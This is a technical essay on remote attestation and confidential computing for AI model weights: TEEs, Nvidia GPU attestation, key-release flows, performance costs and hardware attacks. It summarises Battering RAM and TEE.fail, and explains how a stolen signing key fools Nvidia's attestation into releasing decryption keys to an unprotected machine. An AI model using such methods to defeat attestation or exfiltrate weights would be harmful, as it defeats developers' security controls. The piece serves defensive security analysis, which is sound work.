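The last column matters most to a developer that doesn't trust the cloud operator. A signature from Amazon's hardware is good evidence that a rogue employee hasn't changed what the machine is running, but weak evidence that Amazon hasn't. AWS also rents out machines whose reports are signed with keys from AMD, which doesn't run the datacenter. Nvidia seems to find Nitro good enough for its own online verification service. The error codes in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* include a failure to download a "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests that the service runs in an enclave at Amazon.

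### Remote attestation step by step

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The attester is the machine being examined, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to hand over weights. One company can fill two roles, and many developers would want to be both verifier and relying party. The manufacturer supplies certificates for its chips, along with reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

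1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The attester's hardware signs a report containing the nonce, its measurements and its security settings.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy.
4. The verifier asks the manufacturer whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
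5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The relying party takes the verifier's result, applies its own rules and decides.

Like the challenge in a timing check, the nonce stops the operator from reusing a saved answer. It proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. The measurements in the report may date from the last restart, possibly months earlier, and would not show whether someone has broken into the running software since.

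An operator could also try to answer the challenge with a report from an honest machine and receive the secret on a dishonest one. To prevent this, the attester puts a public key in its report and the relying party encrypts the secret to that key, so only the machine that made the report can decrypt it. Intel includes this key among the things a verifier can check in its processors' reports, along with the signature, the firmware level and the measurements.

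A relying party can receive the verifier's result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier. The passport model is convenient for a machine that deals with many services, but the signed result can become out of date. A developer guarding weights would probably prefer the background check, which produces a new result for each request but fails whenever the verifier is offline.

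Customers can run a verifier themselves, but they still depend on the manufacturer. Intel notes that even a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's services. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of this data on the premises for sites cut off from the internet, but a chip whose certificate Nvidia has revoked may still pass until someone updates the copies. In its review of Intel's technology, Google says that customers may delegate verification to an outside service but must own the decision. That is sensible advice, especially when the cloud provider being checked runs the service.

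### A virtual machine the operator can't read

The procedure is most useful with a trusted execution environment (TEE), because a report that approved software is running means little if the operator can read that software's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both protect a whole virtual machine (VM). The processor encrypts each protected VM's memory with a separate key. The hypervisor can still start and stop the VM and allocate its memory, but it can read only encrypted data there.

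AMD and Intel chips produce these reports differently. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. On Intel's, the VM gets a report from a protected module on the host and passes it to a separate protected program, the quoting enclave, which signs it. The signed report is called a quote, and its certificates lead back to Intel. Both reports cover the VM's starting contents and the version of the underlying firmware.

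A GPU complicates this because it has its own memory and connects to the CPU over a link that the operator can tap. Nvidia added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD EPYC processors, SEV-SNP enabled and eight H100s. Their setup didn't yet support several GPUs in this mode, so they gave a protected VM one H100 and modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed between them.

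Several small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, verifies and decrypts incoming commands, and seems to set up the protected memory and produce the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues can't be sure which processor does these last two jobs, since Nvidia's talks and patents are inconsistent and the firmware is secret. This makes little difference to the user, who has to trust both candidates anyway.

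The GPU and the driver in the VM then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has four keys because it uses separate keys for each direction and for ordinary and privileged software.

To load weights, the VM encrypts them in its own memory and puts the encrypted copy in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also see. A copy engine fetches the copy, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The host can't read this region, and once a program on the GPU has accessed it, the hardware stops that program from using unprotected memory. Each channel counts its messages, so an attacker who resends an old encrypted message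 gets an error.

The GPU makes its own report for the VM to check and signs it with a key derived from its fused secret and its firmware measurements. Five certificates link that key to Nvidia's root. The report can hold 64 measurements, and the checking software compares them with two files of reference values, one for the GPU's built-in firmware (the VBIOS) and one for the firmware that the driver loads. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

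That second file, the "driver" manifest, has a misleading name. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver gives it and never checks the driver itself. The VM's half of the 44 keys comes from the driver, so a malicious driver could leak them. The processor's report therefore has to cover the driver, which is an easier target than the GPU and which a verifier that checks only the GPU would miss.

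### What the researchers found

Gu and colleagues first tried to read the GPU's control registers from outside the VM, as a hostile administrator would. They made about 4.2 million reads, one for every four bytes of a 16-megabyte space. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but another 1,042 locations still returned data. Nvidia hasn't published what most registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why those locations need to stay visible.

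They then examined six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the commands but leave the surrounding bookkeeping data in plain text, including the markers that show which message to read next. An attacker on the host could follow the GPU's activity and might reorder, repeat or skip commands. Large management transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so timing reveals something about their size. The commands that erase memory are signed but not encrypted, and an attacker could tamper with the signal that reports when erasure is complete.

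These weaknesses leak information about what the GPU is doing and leave some room for interference, but none gives an attacker the weights or the prompts. The researchers reported them to Nvidia and suggested encrypting the bookkeeping and disguising the timing.

The bigger uncertainty concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the GPU, because weights and prompts pass through it. Its source code is closed. Gu and colleagues saw it fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, and inferred the rest. Their inference is reasonable, and Nvidia has every incentive to get this right, but customers still largely have to trust Nvidia for the most important part of the system.

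### What newer chips add

A frontier model is spread over many GPUs, and the intermediate results they exchange can reveal a lot about the prompts, though the weights mostly stay where they are. On Hopper, a later software mode lets one VM use several GPUs. It encrypts the traffic between the GPUs and the processor but leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell, the next generation, to encrypt those links.

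Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, which calls it the first platform to protect a whole rack this way. This is an improvement for the largest models because they run on whole racks.

Verification gets longer too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "composite device", in which each part produces evidence and a lead component collects it for the verifier. For a rack, that means reports from 72 GPUs, the processors and the switches between them. If one GPU fails verification, that should be enough to keep the model off the rack, since that GPU would receive a share of the weights. Nvidia already publishes reference values for switches and network cards, according to the IETF, the internet standards body.

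The staging buffer should also disappear eventually. Under a scheme called Trusted I/O, the processor checks the GPU's identity and then lets it read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. This takes fewer steps, so it exposes less bookkeeping. But the processor, the GPU and the operating system all need new support for it. Initial Linux support arrived only in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver at about that time still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

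### A machine that passes

Suppose a developer agrees to let a clinic run a small closed model on the clinic's own server, which has an AMD processor and one H100. The developer built the VM image, including the Nvidia driver, so it knows what hash the image should produce. It also runs the verifier.

The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce. The VM creates a key pair, and AMD's security processor signs a report that ties the public key and the nonce to the hash of the VM's starting contents. The verifier uses the chip ID and firmware version in the report to fetch the chip's certificate from AMD. It confirms that AMD's root key signed an intermediate AMD key, which signed the certificate, the same chain as in AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*. It also finds that the hash matches the developer's image, the firmware is recent enough and debugging is off. AMD suggests that verifiers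 decide whether to accept machines on which two threads share a processor core, since sharing can leak information. The developer requires the clinic to turn off this sharing, and the clinic has done so.

The GPU is next, with its own nonce. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 results that come back. The nonce in the report matches the one sent. Nvidia issued the certificates and hasn't revoked them. The driver version is 550.90.07, Nvidia's reference values for that version have a valid signature, and every measurement matches them. Secure boot is on, debugging is off, and the overall result is "true".

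The developer still has to apply its own policy, checking that the chip IDs belong to machines the clinic registered and that the driver isn't older than the policy allows. Its key broker then encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the public key in AMD's report, and the model starts.

### The same machine refused

Three months later, one of the H100's memory channels becomes faulty. Diagnostics permanently disable the channel by burning fuses. The GPU works normally without it but fails attestation after the restart.

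NVIDIA explains that the repair changes the measurements, and that older drivers, including 550.90.07, come with reference values that don't account for the change. The mismatch doesn't involve an attack, and driver 550.127.05 or later fixes it.

Updating the driver changes the VM image, so the image's hash changes too. If the developer hasn't approved the new hash, the GPU will now pass but the VM will fail. To avoid an outage, the developer should add the new hash to its list before the clinic updates and remove the old one afterward.

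The repaired GPU looked the same to the verifier as a tampered one. If a mismatch persists with supported software, NVIDIA generally advises operators to stop using the machine and find a replacement, which here would have meant sending back a healthy GPU. Accepting an attacker's tampered GPU would be worse, and this could happen if staff who have seen several harmless failures start to override them.

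| What the verifier finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nonce | An old report, or a software fault | Ask again with a new nonce |
| No reference values for the version | An unsupported driver or firmware | Install a supported version |
| Nvidia has revoked the driver's or VBIOS's certificate | Nvidia no longer allows that version | Change to one still in force |
| Nvidia has revoked the GPU's certificate | Nvidia no longer vouches for that device | Stop using the GPU and replace it |
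| Measurements differ | Development mode, a repair or tampering | Reset in production mode, update, then replace if it still fails |

Outdated processor firmware is a more ordinary reason for refusal. Intel grades a machine "UpToDate" if it has the latest firmware and no known problems, and "OutOfDate" if it is missing security updates. An intermediate grade, "SWHardeningNeeded", means the firmware is current but the software in the VM also needs a fix. Intel's service can't detect whether the VM has that fix, so the developer has to know from its own records whether the image with that hash includes it.

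A strict developer would refuse every machine without the latest update from the day it came out, including those of customers who needed a week to test it. Intel describes giving customers a grace period, which is hard to avoid in practice. But attackers can read the security notice too, and a month is a long time to leave a published flaw unpatched. A sensible policy would base the period on the flaw's severity, with perhaps two days for one that exposes memory and several weeks for a minor one. Cloud operators can make the change easier on AMD machines by running new firmware while still reporting the old version to customers, then switching the reported version once customers are ready.

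Developers will eventually refuse a machine because of its age, and no update can fix this. Intel stops checking a processor for new flaws when its servicing period ends, and after the next security event, machines that use it no longer get a positive attestation result. The customer then has to replace the hardware, even if it still works, or find a developer with a looser policy.

Validating attestations takes skill. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had trouble with it in a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC. A small clinic would probably rely on an outside service, and would then have to trust another company.

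### What a pass doesn't prove

A matching hash proves that the machine loaded the program the developer approved, but that program can still be insecure. If the program that serves the model has a bug that lets a user read its memory, every attested copy has the same bug. The protection technology has also had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and note that fixing such flaws requires timely firmware and microcode updates.

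An approved VM may also let in people it shouldn't. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies manage VMs with Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster, and that its administrators can open a command line inside a protected VM and read whatever the VM can read. The encryption keeps out the hypervisor, but the approved software itself gives administrators this access.

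Schambach and colleagues propose measuring the application as well as the VM and giving the decryption keys only to the application. They also remove the functions that would let someone inside the VM copy the application's memory. A developer could instead leave remote login out of the image, which is simpler and probably safer but makes the machine harder to repair.

A pass also doesn't show that the machine's owner is entitled to anything. Nvidia's certificate proves that Nvidia made the chip, but an H100 smuggled to Shenzhen is still genuine and can run approved firmware as well as one in Ohio. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network, which should admit only laptops the company owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The developer therefore needs a list of particular chips and a reason to believe it knows who holds them. That requires customer checks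 and, for some buyers, the location checks described earlier.

Attestation is weakest as evidence of how a model is used. An approved program produces the same hash whether it summarises X-rays or writes malicious code, because the prompts arrive after the measurement. A general program for serving models may even produce the same hash with different weights, unless the developer measures the weights too. A developer could put a misuse filter into the approved software and use attestation to prove that the filter is running, but it would still have to rely on the filter to identify misuse correctly.

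The procedure also takes away some of the customer's privacy. A report identifies the chip and lists exact software versions, which would help an attacker choose a method. If the customer uses the manufacturer's online verification service, the manufacturer also learns which chip is being verified and when. This discloses much less than sharing prompts or records would, but a defence ministry might object.

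### Signatures that are hard to replace

SEV-SNP, TDX and the H100 all sign their reports with ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public key, which appears in every certificate. An attacker with that secret key could then sign reports for an unprotected computer, and verifiers would accept them.

A chip can't change its signature method as easily as a website, which can do it with a software update, because the chip's identity comes from fuses and its first check of the firmware runs from permanent memory. New firmware could create a post-quantum key, but the chip's old ECDSA key would have to certify it. Anyone who had broken the old key could therefore certify a false new key.

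Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the keys of particular devices instead of relying on the manufacturer's certificate. An operator could use this approach as a workaround by having each chip create a post-quantum key now, while ECDSA is still safe, and recording it. Doing this for 100,000 GPUs would be laborious, and each chip's firmware would still have to keep the new key secret.

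Building the new method in from the start is much better. Caliptra's current design signs each certificate twice, once with ECDSA and once with ML-DSA, a post-quantum method approved by the US standards agency NIST. If the verifier checks both signatures, a forger has to break both. The ML-DSA signature takes up 4,627 bytes, against 96 for the ECDSA one, which is trivial for a server but large for the small memories where chips keep their certificates. Version 2.1, which ABI Research dates to October 2025, also adds ML-KEM, a post-quantum way to agree on encryption keys. CHIPS Alliance presents it as a defence against spies who record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. That threat is more serious for a clinic's patient records than for the weights of a 2026 model, which will probably be worth little by then.

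New methods can introduce new flaws. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked the ML-DSA circuit in Caliptra by analysing its power consumption. The 2.1 release has countermeasures against this type of attack, but they protect only chips made from the new design. If a similar flaw turns up after a chip has shipped, its owner may have to restrict physical access to the machine until it is replaced.

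## Sending weights to machines the developer does not own

Attestation lets a developer check a computer remotely, so it could send a closed model to a hospital's or a bank's own server. Some of these customers will never use a hosted model because their rules require patient or client records to stay on site. Others use a model so heavily that they would rather buy hardware than pay per token. Nvidia publishes a blueprint, or reference architecture, for serving both groups this way. According to Nvidia's *Introduction*, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and never sees the customer's inputs or outputs.

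That promise holds up fairly well against a nosy administrator but is much weaker against a customer willing to open the server, and in this arrangement the customer owns it.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose an insurer whose lawyers won't let medical claims leave the premises buys a server with eight GPUs, and a developer agrees to supply a closed model for it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the steps in order.

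1. The developer builds and signs a VM image that contains the software for serving the model. It encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which states the measurements and settings a machine must have to receive the key.
2. The developer stores the key and the policy in a key management system, a service that holds keys and controls their use.
3. The insurer's administrators set up the server's firmware and operating system, switch the GPUs to confidential mode and start the VM from the developer's image.
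4. The processor and the GPUs go through attestation, and the verifier checks their evidence against the policy.
5. The key broker, which is part of the key management system, confirms who is asking and that the verifier approved. It then sends the key into the VM over an encrypted channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts taking requests.

The developer can mail the encrypted weights on a disk, since they are useless without the key. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, anything that handles readable weights, prompts or answers has to run inside the attested VM. Even an ordinary monitoring tool on the host would break this protection if it recorded requests in readable form.

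For companies that use Kubernetes, Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version that puts each small group of containers in its own protected VM. In this version, the broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service, which may use Nvidia's or Intel's online service to check chips made by that company. If the machine passes, the VM gets a token and uses it to request a particular secret. The protection doesn't extend to the network, so applications have to encrypt their own traffic.

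The insurer should try to break this setup before relying on it. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests starting with a harmless test key, then changing the image, switching off the GPUs' confidential mode or letting a certificate expire. Each change should stop the key from arriving and produce an error that names the measurement or rule responsible. The developer can also stop the key from arriving by disabling it, and so can end the deployment.

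### Who sets the rules and who holds the key

The developer and the customer do not have equal checks on each other, even though the developer decides which machines qualify for the key and the customer decides what happens to its own data.

| Party | Decides | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which software, firmware and chips may receive the key | Signed evidence from the processor and GPUs | The chipmakers, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware |
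| Customer | Who may use the model, where answers go, how long logs last | The image's signature and measurements, and the network traffic | The developer's software, unless it can read the code |
| Administrators of the server | When the machine runs and when to update it | Error messages from the verifier and broker | That the developer's VM won't attack the host |
| Operator of the key broker | Nothing by default, since it applies the developer's policy | The evidence and the requester's identity | The chipmakers' certificates |

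NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the architecture doesn't protect the customer against a malicious image from the developer or an application that logs the prompts. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading all of each other's code, though it accepts that cautious customers may want a source review or an outside audit.

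For an insurer that can't get one, the firewall is probably the best protection. In a setup Nvidia describes as validated, the VM can reach only the key and attestation services and some approved addresses, and nobody can log in to it remotely. The insurer can't read the encrypted traffic to the key service, but it can measure the volume. Key requests are tiny, so gigabytes of traffic to that address would mean something is wrong.

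Under NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the developer or a company it hires runs the verifier and the broker. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, that company is Fortanix, whose products check the machine and store the keys. Fortanix can provide them as an online service or install them on the premises, and other vendors could take its place.

An online broker keeps the key out of the insurer's building, but the insurer then can't restart the model while the service or the connection is down. A running model is unaffected, because attestation usually happens only at startup. An on-site broker removes the dependency on an outside service and is the only option for a site with no internet connection. The developer still controls the release policy, but the key is now in a room the insurer can enter.

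### Where Anthropic's design differs

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company, published a design for the same problem a little earlier. Their *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers models running in a cloud as well as on customers' premises. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host machine and the network.

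The designs differ on whether the software inside the TEE should be secret. Nvidia's design keeps the developer's serving code secret along with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a generic program that loads whatever model it receives and contains no secrets, so that every party can read its source code. Whoever compiles the code could still slip something in, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and gets an identical file. The insurer could then compare its own result with the measurement of the VM on its server.

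This is much better for the customer, but the developer has to reveal some of how it makes its model run fast, which competitors would like to know. Reproducible builds are also laborious, since the compiler, the container and the final packaging all have to give identical results. I expect most developers to prefer Nvidia's version, and only customers with a lot of bargaining power to get this one.

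They also compare three places to run the key service. The easiest is the cloud's built-in key service, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rule and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that, provided the developer can secure the machine and write a verifier without mistakes. The last option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is the hardest to build, partly because some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key when they restart. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this last option at its two highest security levels, which are for models whose theft would be dangerous.

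The warning about key services under someone else's control applies directly to Nvidia's on-site option. If only software rules protect the key, whoever runs that machine can extract it, and the insurer already has the encrypted weights. A developer that agrees to an on-site broker should therefore insist on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

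For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to start, so that requests at any other time get no answer. This slows recovery for the customer, because a server that crashes overnight can't restart until someone at the developer switches the service on.

### Gemini in the customer's building

Google already sells something close to this. In April 2026, NVIDIA said that Gemini models on its Blackwell GPUs were in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, the version of Google's cloud that runs in a customer's own datacenter. Google Cloud names Dell as a supplier of the eight-GPU servers. Google says its customers include organisations that couldn't use the latest AI because they had to keep their data on the premises for regulatory or similar reasons.

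Nvidia promotes confidential computing mainly as a benefit to customers, whose prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted while the model processes them. The Paypers says it also protects the model's owner from unauthorised access and tampering.

Google's arrangement differs from the insurer's mainly in that Google manages the infrastructure as well as supplying the model. In Nvidia's blueprint, the server's administrators work for the customer or its contractor, so the developer has to treat them as possible thieves. When Google manages the machines, fewer of the customer's staff have a reason to touch them. But the customer still owns the building, and Nvidia says the product also covers air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection. There, the service that releases the key has to run on site, and Google can't monitor it remotely.

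### What the protection costs

Few customers would accept encryption that halved a model's speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect of confidential computing on performance, using a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each model with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

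The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. With 32 requests at a time, each reading 1,024 tokens and writing 2,048, the protection cut output by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. For the insurer, a 3% loss on eight GPUs is about a quarter of one GPU's output.

An insurer that installed the standard software could lose far more. On an unpatched version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, confidential mode cut a small model's output by 34% to 39%, or about three GPUs' worth on a server of eight. Each GPU had to wait while new tokens were copied to the CPU, which normally happens in the background. With patches that restored background copying, a larger model lost less than 1%.

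The processor also launches each piece of work on the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per launch. A 9-billion-weight model on vLLM needed about 185 launches for each step of generating an answer. These added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51, and output fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Recording the whole launch sequence once and having the GPU replay it removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

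Software can't remove the performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Reading a prompt produces much more of that traffic than writing an answer, so the loss is greatest when answers are short. With 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, it was 14%. An insurer that wanted a yes or no on each claim would be near that end of the range, while one that wanted full summaries would see little loss. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower in the better configurations.

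NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on eight of the newer B300s with patched software. Across fourteen combinations of load and prompt length, performance ranged from 92.5% to 99.0% of the unprotected level and averaged about 96%, so 98% is near the top of the range.

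The two sources' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. With 32 requests at a time and 1,024 tokens each way, Nvidia measured a 6.3% loss. Asad and Grunseid, using a different model and GPU, measured 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another. Their headline figure is lower because it comes from tests with longer answers. Both sources have some interest in a low number, since Nvidia sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but Asad and Grunseid's paper reports its bad results in detail.

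Neither source measured startup time. Copying data from the processor to the GPU was as slow as 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection on, compared with 51.6 with it off. At those speeds, loading 150 gigabytes of weights onto a GPU would take about 43 seconds instead of three, a negligible delay for a model that runs for months.

### Machines that can't take part

Model size is a more serious limit. Nvidia's encrypted links join up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one server. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least two servers of B200s. The server in Nvidia's validated setup has eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with about 760 GiB of memory in total, roughly half the size of Kimi K3's weights.

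The largest models therefore run badly or not at all under this scheme, while mid-sized models fit comfortably. Nvidia also does not list its 72-GPU GB200 racks as supported hardware. The fully encrypted Vera Rubin rack should remove the size limit for customers who can afford one.

In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports hearing at an industry workshop that Google's own accelerators had no equivalent protection in October 2025. That may help explain why Google offers Gemini on Nvidia hardware to customers who want it on their premises. Nvidia's head start seems to be partly luck, since it began the research about six years earlier because one customer asked.

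As a workaround for accelerators without native support for confidential computing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the accelerator to the processor's TEE and letting nothing else communicate with it. Data then travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and they concede that the method isn't fully secure. This might be acceptable in a guarded cloud, but on a customer's premises a thief would target that connection first. A developer whose model runs only on such chips would therefore do better to adapt it for Nvidia's.

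### When the customer is the attacker

People who can open a server in a cloud usually have no particular use for the weights inside, whereas the insurer has both the model and the machine in its basement, and as much time as it wants to try to extract the weights. Nvidia and the companies that make the processors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

Researchers showed in 2025 how much that exclusion matters. Intel describes two attacks, WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue University) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham), that used a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October, the WireTap group extended its attack to current DDR5 servers and named the new attack TEE.fail.

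The Battering RAM device costs $50, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) describes its likely user as a rogue cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. They also report that a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand parts.

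| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An operator or insider with limited physical access | Anyone with physical access to the server |
| Equipment | $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Exposed on Intel | Data inside protected programs, which the attacker could read or change | Keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines |
| Exposed on AMD | Protected VMs, in which the attacker could plant hidden backdoors | Signing keys in use inside a protected VM |
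| Vendors' reply | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope, and no fix is planned |

The vendors have held the same position since before the attacks, though Intel noted that some of its Xeon processors have an extra memory-encryption feature that can help against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names the processors affected by the later attack. They include the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon, which are the two Intel generations on Nvidia's list for the reference architecture.

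*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so an observer can recognise when data repeats. The encryption is built into the processor, so fixing the problem requires new hardware, not just an update. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's earlier design for ordinary PCs was stronger in this respect. The server version gave up some of that strength to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

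A stolen signing key is worse than a leak from one program, because the thief can use it to sign a report that any computer is properly protected. Chuang and colleagues used one to pass Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection, and the GPU report they presented came from a different computer. The same deception would work on a key broker, though they didn't attack a weight delivery. The broker would accept the evidence and release the decryption key, and the customer could save the decrypted weights to a disk while the developer's log showed an ordinary startup.

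A thief needs to copy the weights only once. Chuang and colleagues broke into Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, and extracting that key from a single machine exposed the whole network. A developer that ships the same weights to fifty customers has much the same problem, because a thief can target the least careful customer. Encrypting each copy with a different key would limit the damage from a leaked key, but a thief who decrypted any one copy would still have the weights.

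A software attack published in May 2026 doesn't require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive the keys that sign their reports. Someone with that secret could make an outdated machine look fully updated. Milan is also on Nvidia's supported list, but here the developer can simply refuse to release keys to it.

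### What would make delivery safer

Confidential computing still prevents the easiest theft, in which an administrator copies the weights with ordinary tools. A thief must either have some skill and reach the hardware unnoticed, or find a software flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the industry's standard, which is to make an attack no longer "economically or logically viable". That was a reasonable claim for many secrets when an attack cost $170,000, but it isn't reasonable for the weights of a frontier model when an attack costs $1,000.

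Developers usually rely on contracts to protect weights on customers' machines, and for most customers this works fairly well. An insurer, for example, has little use for stolen weights and a lot to lose in court. But a contract deters the company more than it deters a technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service, and it works only if the developer finds out about the theft. Checking customers before sending the weights helps the developer choose whom to trust.

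The developer could require tamper protection, such as a sealed case with sensors that erase the keys when someone opens it. Servers need repairs, however, so a technician the developer trusts would have to visit whenever a memory module failed. A company like Google that already manages its customers' machines could handle these visits, but a smaller developer would struggle. Occasional inspections are less useful here than against smuggling, since the thief can remove the device before the inspector arrives.

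Some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a known cloud datacenter, or by accepting only particular processors in secure places. Neither check would stop the insurer, whose processor is on the developer's list and is where it should be. Location still matters, because machines in guarded datacenters are harder to tamper with, as *TEE Anchor* points out. The insurer could put its server in an independent datacenter whose staff work for neither side. Its data would leave the building, but the TEE would keep the staff from reading it, and the insurer would no longer have unsupervised access to the hardware. This is probably the best compromise for customers whose rules allow it.

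The most dependable safeguard is choosing carefully which models to ship. RAND's two highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for TEEs that protect against physical attacks. The server processors on Nvidia's list don't offer that, so a model dangerous enough to need those levels shouldn't go to a building the developer doesn't control. Shipping a model that open models have already matched is less risky, because a thief could download something as good. Open models are about three months behind on general tests, so a developer that shipped last year's model would mostly be risking revenue.

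### Choosing how to deliver a model

According to Nvidia, a hosted service protects the developer's model, running open weights in the customer's own environment protects the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. The last claim depends on nobody tampering with the server, so the developer has to consider what would happen if somebody did.

The case for a hosted service is strong if leaked weights would give others a serious weapon. The developer can still refuse requests, close accounts and look for misuse, which is much harder to do when prompts stay inside a customer's protected VM. Hosting is also cheaper for customers with modest traffic. Its main drawback is that customers' data has to leave their own systems, which is the reason for sending them the weights in the first place.

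Attested delivery suits models whose theft would harm the developer's business more than the public. The insurer needs a model that can read and summarise claims, not one that can write exploits. A year-old, mid-sized model would be enough, and it would fit easily on eight GPUs. The developer earns money from a customer it couldn't otherwise serve, and the arrangement satisfies the insurer's lawyers.

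Releasing the weights openly makes sense once there is little left to protect. The customer can inspect the model, change it and keep running it if the developer goes out of business, and nobody has to maintain a key broker. The developer permanently gives up most of its control, so it has to be confident about what people will do with the model, including after they retrain it.

A defence ministry that wants the strongest security model for its own networks is a hard case. It has more reason than any other customer to keep its prompts on its own machines, but it wants the model a developer should be least willing to ship. It also has guards, vetted staff and experience keeping secrets, which an insurer hosting a model in its basement would lack. A developer might reasonably send the ministry weights it would send to nobody else, provided the developer's own engineers install the machines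 and are present whenever anyone opens them.

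## Keeping weights from leaving the datacenter

The weights of most closed frontier models stay in datacenters that the developer owns or rents. Guards control the doors, and customers send requests to the model without ever receiving the weights. A thief has to reach the weights and then get a very large file out, so the defenders have two chances to stop the theft.

### Five levels, set by the attacker

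Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and seizing the building by force. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

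| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login, standard security products |
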